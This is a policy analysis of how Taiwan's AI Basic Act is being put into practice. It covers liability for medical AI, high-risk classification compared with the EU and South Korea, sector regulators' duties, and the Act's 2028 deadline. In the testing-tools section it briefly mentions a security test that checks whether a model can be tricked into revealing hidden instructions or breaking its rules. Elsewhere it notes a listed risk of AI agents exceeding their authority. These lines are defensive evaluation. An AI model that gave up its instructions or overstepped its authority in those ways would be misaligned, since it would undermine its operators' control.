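Chambers and JD Supra both interpret the Act as placing no obligations on companies itself, so even the warnings are mandatory for a company only once its regulator requires them under another law.

Article 17 likewise requires the government to define who is responsible when high-risk AI causes harm, which could be the developer, the organisation using the system or the person operating it. The government must also define the conditions of liability, such as whether a victim must prove negligence, and set up a system of remedies, compensation or insurance. Because of the word "or", different regulators could choose different options.

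Article 18 gives public bodies until January 2028 to fill gaps in their laws, which should include gaps in the rules on accountability, remedies and compensation. The National Human Rights Commission objected that the Act provides no mechanism for checking whether these rules are in place or working. The criticism is fair. The Special Committee supervises AI affairs in general and could press a slow ministry, but no article specifically requires it to check the rules.

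The second paragraph of Article 17 exempts AI research and development before practical use, unless it involves testing in a real environment or using the results to provide a product or service. A hospital that trains a model on archived scans would be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it tried the model on patients in a ward or offered the finished model as a service. The Act does not define a "real environment", so running the model on current patients' scans without showing their doctors the results could count as either research or a test.

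The exemption means the government does not have to create special liability rules for early research. It does not give researchers immunity, so ordinary law still applies if a researcher negligently injures someone.

### What an injured patient can do now

Article 17 gives an injured person no claim against a company or a doctor, so that person has to rely on existing law until the government writes the new rules. An AI system is not a legal person, so the claim has to be against a human being or an organisation. Chambers sets out the main options.

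Article 184 of the Civil Code applies to anyone who intentionally or negligently wrongfully infringes another person's rights. The victim must prove fault and, according to the prevailing view among courts and scholars, that it caused the injury. Article 7 of the Consumer Protection Act is more favourable to the victim. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its product unless it proves that the product met the technical and professional standards of reasonably expected safety before it went on the market.

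If software that reads scans misses a tumour, the radiologist accepts the result, and the patient's treatment starts too late, the patient would have to show under Article 184 that the radiologist was negligent in trusting the software. Chang Kuan-chun (張冠群), a professor of insurance law, explains in *醫療人工智慧的責任、監理與責任保險問題* (2026) that this is difficult because nobody may be able to reconstruct how the model reached its result, and the error may lie with the developer or with a hospital that failed to monitor the system. Doctors may be liable for following a bad recommendation, but once the software is more accurate than they are, they may also be liable for not using it.

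Someone suing the developer under Article 7 would not have to prove negligence, but the developer could argue that software is a service and not a product. Chang wants Taiwanese law to prevent that dispute by defining medical AI software as a product, as the EU's revised product liability directive does. Liability under Article 7 also depends on the standards met before release, but some medical AI keeps changing afterwards as it learns from new data, so the version that missed the tumour may not be the one the developer tested.

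Liao sees Article 17 as a legal basis for compulsory insurance or a scheme that compensates patients without requiring proof of fault, like Taiwan's existing relief for people harmed by medicines. Under Liao's proposal, doctors would remain responsible for the final decision and developers for defects. A fund paid for by the government, hospitals and industry would cover cases in which nobody was at fault. Chang considers similar schemes and suggests making the hospital the main defendant, since it chose the system and can absorb the cost more easily than a doctor.

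A no-fault scheme seems a good fit for errors that nobody can trace, but it would remove only the need to prove negligence. Somebody would still have to decide whether the patient got worse because of the late diagnosis or would have done so anyway. Chang's proposal for the courts could help here. If a patient shows that the system malfunctioned and that this probably contributed to the injury, the court would presume causation unless the manufacturer disproved it.

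Medical compensation would be a poor model for a rejected job applicant, who has no injury to treat and may not have got the job anyway. A right to an explanation and a fresh review by a person would probably help more. This difference in remedies is a good reason to leave the details to each regulator, although victims will wait longer in sectors where the regulator is slow.

### Who decides in the European Union and South Korea

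In the European Union, lawmakers wrote the categories into the AI Act itself. Liao describes two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. It can be part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or it can be used in one of eight sensitive areas, which include recruitment, education and access to essential services such as credit. A system in one of these areas can still be excluded if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or basic rights. The company that supplies the system classifies it first, and market surveillance authorities can check the result.

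The European Commission was due by 2 February 2026 to publish classification guidelines to help companies with that decision, but it did not release a draft until May, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

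South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses the term "high-impact" and requires companies to judge before launch whether their own systems qualify. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (이근우) describes two conditions in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), written for the news site iNews24. The system must be used in one of the areas listed in the law, such as healthcare, recruitment or lending, and its effect must be serious enough. A company that cannot decide may ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system qualifies. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, but the duties already apply.

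Korean officials consider how often harm might occur and how much control a person really has over the outcome. Under Taiwan's inherent-risk rule, frequency has no set role, and human review does not count when it serves as a safeguard. Lee contrasts a program that corrects spelling in CVs with one that ranks the applicants. Only the ranking program is likely to be high-impact, even if a manager simply approves its list. Taiwan's regulators would probably reach the same result by treating the two programs as separate uses.

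Electricity used for training would be unlikely to qualify as high-risk by itself under the European and Korean definitions, which centre on health, safety and basic rights. Korea does list energy supply, but that means AI used to provide energy. Taiwan's definition is wider because it also covers property, social order, national security and the environment.

In Taiwan, regulators decide whether a product is high-risk, rather than companies, which have an obvious interest in a low rating. But a product can be on sale there for months or years before a regulator considers it, while a Korean company has to determine its product's classification before launch.

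## How sector regulators turn the framework into rules

When AI risks in a sector need managing, the second paragraph of Article 16 requires that sector's regulator to write risk-based rules that follow the framework and to help industries write their own guidelines and codes of conduct. The regulator must also restrict or ban uses of AI that cause the harms listed in Article 5, but only as other laws allow.

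### Why a regulator may need a new statute

Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act, which 章 quotes, distinguishes two kinds of rules that a ministry can issue without a parliamentary vote. A regulation (法規命令) binds the public, but a ministry can issue one only if a statute authorises it, and the regulation must name that statute and stay within its limits. An administrative rule (行政規則) needs no such authorisation but only organises work inside government and has no direct legal effect on anyone outside.

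Article 16 requires regulators to write rules but does not specify what they may demand of companies or how they may punish a breach. A regulator that relied on this article alone to fine a company would have a weak legal basis.

Suppose the Ministry of Labour is worried about software that screens job applicants. The law already forbids employers to reject applicants for being women, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. But requiring every developer to pass a bias test before selling such software would create a new duty, so the ministry would have to find authority for it in a statute it already administers or ask parliament to pass a new one.

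Under the framework, regulators can base a ban on existing statutes or on later ones written with AI in mind. They are to restrict or ban a harmful use if current technology cannot effectively control or reduce the risk, a condition that Article 16 does not contain. This condition is reasonable for a complete ban, which would be excessive if a simple filter solved the problem. It fits restrictions less well, because a regulator may want to restrict a use when companies are not applying an available technical fix.

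### Choosing a response

In the fourth step of MODA's procedure, the regulator grades how well existing measures cover each risk it has identified. "Full" means the measures can effectively prevent the harm, "partial" means they can reduce it but not rule it out, and "insufficient" means they have little to do with the risk. If there are no existing measures, the regulator records this in a separate box. The grades help the regulator decide which risks to deal with first, and any grade below "full" calls for a new measure.

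In 2023, for example, parliament amended four laws, including the Criminal Code, to create a legal basis for quickly reporting and removing sexual images altered with AI, according to MODA's gender assessment. Removal helps only after someone has made the image and posted it, so "partial" would be a fair grade for these laws. A new measure could deal with the tools that produce such images.

Under the framework, regulators can choose from a wide range of measures. One of the milder options is to bring companies and experts together to write an industry code, then reward companies that follow it with public praise or an advantage in government procurement. Regulators can also help companies comply by publishing self-assessment checklists and worked examples, running training, or setting up a single contact point for small firms.

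Disclosure duties are stricter. The regulator can ask companies for documents and verifiable information, and require them to give users clear notices and disclose deepfakes and other generated content. For greater risks, it can consider review before launch, which might include an impact assessment, an audit by an accredited outside body, or records that allow investigators to trace what a system did. If a system affects the interests of particular groups, such as indigenous peoples or new immigrants, the regulator can also ask companies to provide a way to complain. The strictest option is to restrict or prohibit a system. Regulators can combine measures and do not have to try the mild ones first.

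MODA mentions special legal conditions only for restrictions and bans, which could mislead a regulator, because a compulsory audit or approval also imposes a duty on companies and so needs a basis in statute. For each new measure, officials use the checklist to record its type, how it reduces the risk and whether it might affect innovation, but there is no box for the legal basis, the office responsible or a completion date. Adding those boxes would show early which measures need a bill.

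### The cost of not using AI

Regulators must weigh the risks of AI against the losses from not using it, including missed opportunities and weaker services. For example, software that reads scans will sometimes miss a tumour, but patients at a rural hospital without the software may wait weeks for a radiologist, and that delay can also harm them.

The instruction is sensible, but MODA gives no method for the comparison, and the checklist has no separate place for the result. Its closest question is about innovation, and the answers are more likely to cover a developer's costs than a patient's benefit. Regulators could also use the instruction to justify doing very little, and without a written comparison they would be hard to challenge.

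Article 11 also favours new technology when rules conflict. Ko's bill, which 章 quotes, would also have had the state amend other laws where necessary, but the final text drops that part. It also leaves unclear which rules count as "related" to AI and which are the "other" rules they might conflict with.

章 applies Article 11 to university theses. The law on academic degrees requires the national library to let visitors read them on its premises. 章 thinks the library could not rely on Article 11 to train a language model on theses whose authors object to publication, because doing so would be inconsistent with the Act's principles.

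Article 11 is most useful to a sector regulator when officials can reasonably read an old rule in two ways, because it lets them choose the reading that allows a new service. They cannot use the article to excuse a company from a clear duty.

### The two-year deadline

Article 18 requires government bodies to review their laws and administrative measures against the Act. Where these conflict with the Act, or where no law applies, the responsible bodies have two years from its entry into force to resolve the conflict or fill the gap. The deadline is 14 January 2028, counted from the date of promulgation.

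The article requires ministries to complete the changes by then, not just draft them. But only the opposition-controlled parliament can pass a statute, so a ministry could finish its bill on time and still miss the deadline, though the Act sets no penalty for this. Ministries therefore have a reason to prefer guidance, which they can issue themselves, even for risks that need binding rules.

Current law applies until the new rules exist. Where that law has a gap, the sector regulator can interpret the Act, but this power is fairly narrow. A regulator cannot use it to set aside an existing rule, and interpretation alone is unlikely to create a new duty for a company because the Act's duties fall on government. For a single product, a regulator may also have to ask MODA whether it is high-risk and the NSTC what the Act means.

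### Testing tools

MODA's main resource for the testing tools that Article 5 requires is its AI Evaluation Center. 章 describes the center's purpose as helping regulators identify high-risk applications. MODA still runs the center, according to its April 2026 work report.

The ministry's digital industry agency explained the tests in a draft guide, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), which listed ten criteria: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. Testing was voluntary. The first automated version of the tests worked only on large language models and covered only five of the criteria.

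The fairness test changed a personal characteristic in a question, such as sex, religion or disability, and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. The privacy test looked for text formatted as an identity number, phone number or credit card number. The security test checked whether the model could be tricked into revealing its hidden instructions or breaking its rules. The accuracy test checked whether the model used Taiwanese vocabulary, which is useful for a local chatbot but is only a small part of what most people mean by accuracy.

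These tests would help a regulator examine a customer service chatbot, but health and financial regulators need their own tests to find out whether a medical system misses tumours or a credit model misjudges borrowers. The draft also used the European Union's four risk levels, which MODA's later framework does not, so the two documents would have to be reconciled before regulators could use them together.

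In its work report, MODA also promises to work with regulators on their draft rules and to revise the framework based on that experience. Its handbook for the government's own use of AI became official in early 2026 after a year's trial. Tseng (2026), in *From principles to practice*, suggests that the handbook could also influence what auditors and public buyers expect from private companies.

### The impact assessments

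The three assessments that parliament demanded, on human rights, gender, and children and young people, give regulators some evidence about which risks to deal with first. The report on children and young people is *AI 應用發展兒少影響評估報告* (2026). The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI Impact Assessment* page lists the release date as 22 March 2026, while the reports' own timetable lists 20 March.

All three used the scoring method described in the previous section. One questionnaire served for all of them, with separate versions of most scenarios for children, human rights and gender. The highest scores out of 25 were:

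| Assessment | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Deepfakes used for fraud or sexual extortion (18.62) | Algorithms that push certain content (18.06) | Unsuitable generated content (17.22) |
| Human rights | Easier cyberattacks (19.11) | Illegal or harmful generated content (18.96) | Deepfakes that imitate a person (18.60) |
| Gender | Deepfakes (19.52) | Generated messages used for harassment and fraud (18.06) | Content involving gender-based violence (18.02) |

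Deepfakes rank in the top three every time, as CNA also reported. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would provide, because the answers came from the same questionnaires. MODA warns against comparing scores between the reports. It had about two months for the whole exercise and did not collect views directly from children or their carers.

The questionnaire used an earlier, 18-item version of the framework's list of risks. Version 1.0 added cognitive warfare and AI agents that exceed their authority, so neither has a score. The absence of these two risks from the rankings does not mean that experts thought them minor.

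The experts' comments may be more useful to regulators than the scores. In the children's assessment, they called for a complaints procedure in almost every scenario. In the gender assessment, they warned that correcting the training data would not be enough to prevent bias in hiring software, because bias can also come from how its designers define a talented applicant. MODA presents these comments as ideas for later study, not government policy. It is considering a permanent system for repeating the assessments.

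### What regulators have issued

By summer 2026, regulators in several fields had issued guidance on AI, but all of it came before the framework.

| Field | Document | Date | Legal force | Relation to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Guidelines on the use of AI by the financial industry | June 2024 | Administrative guidance | Predates both the Act and the framework |
| Health | Guidelines for medical institutions using generative AI | 29 May 2026 | Guidelines | After the Act, before the framework |
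| Broadcasting | Guidance on AI in broadcast media | 10 June 2026 | Advice | After the Act, before the framework |
| Labour | Guidance on AI in hiring, appraisal and monitoring | In preparation in summer 2026 | None yet | Could be written to follow it |
| Education | Guide to digital teaching | Issued by March 2026 | Guidance for teachers and students | Predates the framework |

Finance has the most developed guidance. According to Tseng, the Financial Supervisory Commission published principles in October 2023, then issued guidelines covering an AI system from purchase or development until the firm stops using it. The commission also encouraged industry associations to put the main points into their own codes, which is close to what Article 16 now requires. Tseng expects more detailed guidance on uses such as credit scoring and fraud detection.

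The health ministry's guidelines cover patient safety, data protection, record-keeping and what hospitals tell patients. They apply only to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Software that marks a suspicious area on a scan would probably fall outside them, even though a mistake could be just as dangerous.

The broadcasting regulator advised broadcasters to disclose AI-generated news content clearly and consistently, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). Four weeks later, MODA included a matching measure in its own disclosure recommendations. The education ministry's guide helps teachers and students use generative AI correctly and safely, according to the children's assessment.

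These documents predate the final checklist. They may still be correct, but each regulator should now go through the checklist to see what its guidance leaves out.

### Expertise, gaps and enforcement

Finance shows why it makes sense to rely on sector regulators. The commission already licenses and inspects financial firms, and Tseng expects its staff to refer to the AI guidelines when they do so. Firms therefore have good reason to follow the guidelines, even though they are not strictly binding. MODA does not license or inspect banks, and it knows less about lending.

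Similar guidance from the Ministry of Labour would probably have less effect, because it would apply to employers in every industry, and most of them do not need the ministry's licence to operate. A bank customer is therefore likely to be better protected than a job applicant, even if similar software scores them both. This difference would result mainly from how much power each regulator already had, rather than from differences in risk, which would justify some variation between sectors.

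Products that cross sectors are harder to assign to a regulator. The children's assessment cites a 2025 Child Welfare League Foundation survey of teenagers who had psychological difficulties and had sought help. Of these, 46.5% tended to confide in generative AI, compared with 41.1% who went to school counsellors and 30.4% who went to mental health professionals. A companion chatbot could concern MODA as an internet service, the health ministry because of the risk of self-harm, and the education ministry if schools recommend it. The experts wanted regulators to cover such chatbots, but neither the Act nor the framework specifies which ministry should lead.

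Deepfakes raise the same difficulty, since they can involve fraud, sexual abuse and false news. Six ministries and commissions already cooperate through iWIN, a body that handles complaints about online content harmful to children. Extending that kind of arrangement would be more practical than having six regulators complete separate checklists. If no ministry takes responsibility, the Special Committee could appoint one to lead.

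MODA has a potential conflict of interest because it is both the framework's author and a sector regulator. If it wanted to classify an internet product as high-risk, it would have to consult itself under Article 5. An outside opinion, perhaps from the NSTC, would be a sensible safeguard.

Guidance is a reasonable way to start, because regulators can change it quickly while they learn how companies use AI. But where existing law only partly covers a serious harm, guidance is not enough, because a careless company can ignore it. In those cases, regulators should be preparing regulations or bills well before January 2028.

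Neither the Act nor the framework lists high-risk applications or requires regulators to publish a list. In summer 2026, Tseng said MODA was still working with ministries to identify them. Publishing the completed checklists, with trade secrets removed, would let companies see which uses a regulator has examined and let the public challenge the result. Otherwise, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether officials cleared a product without a high-risk label or never examined it.
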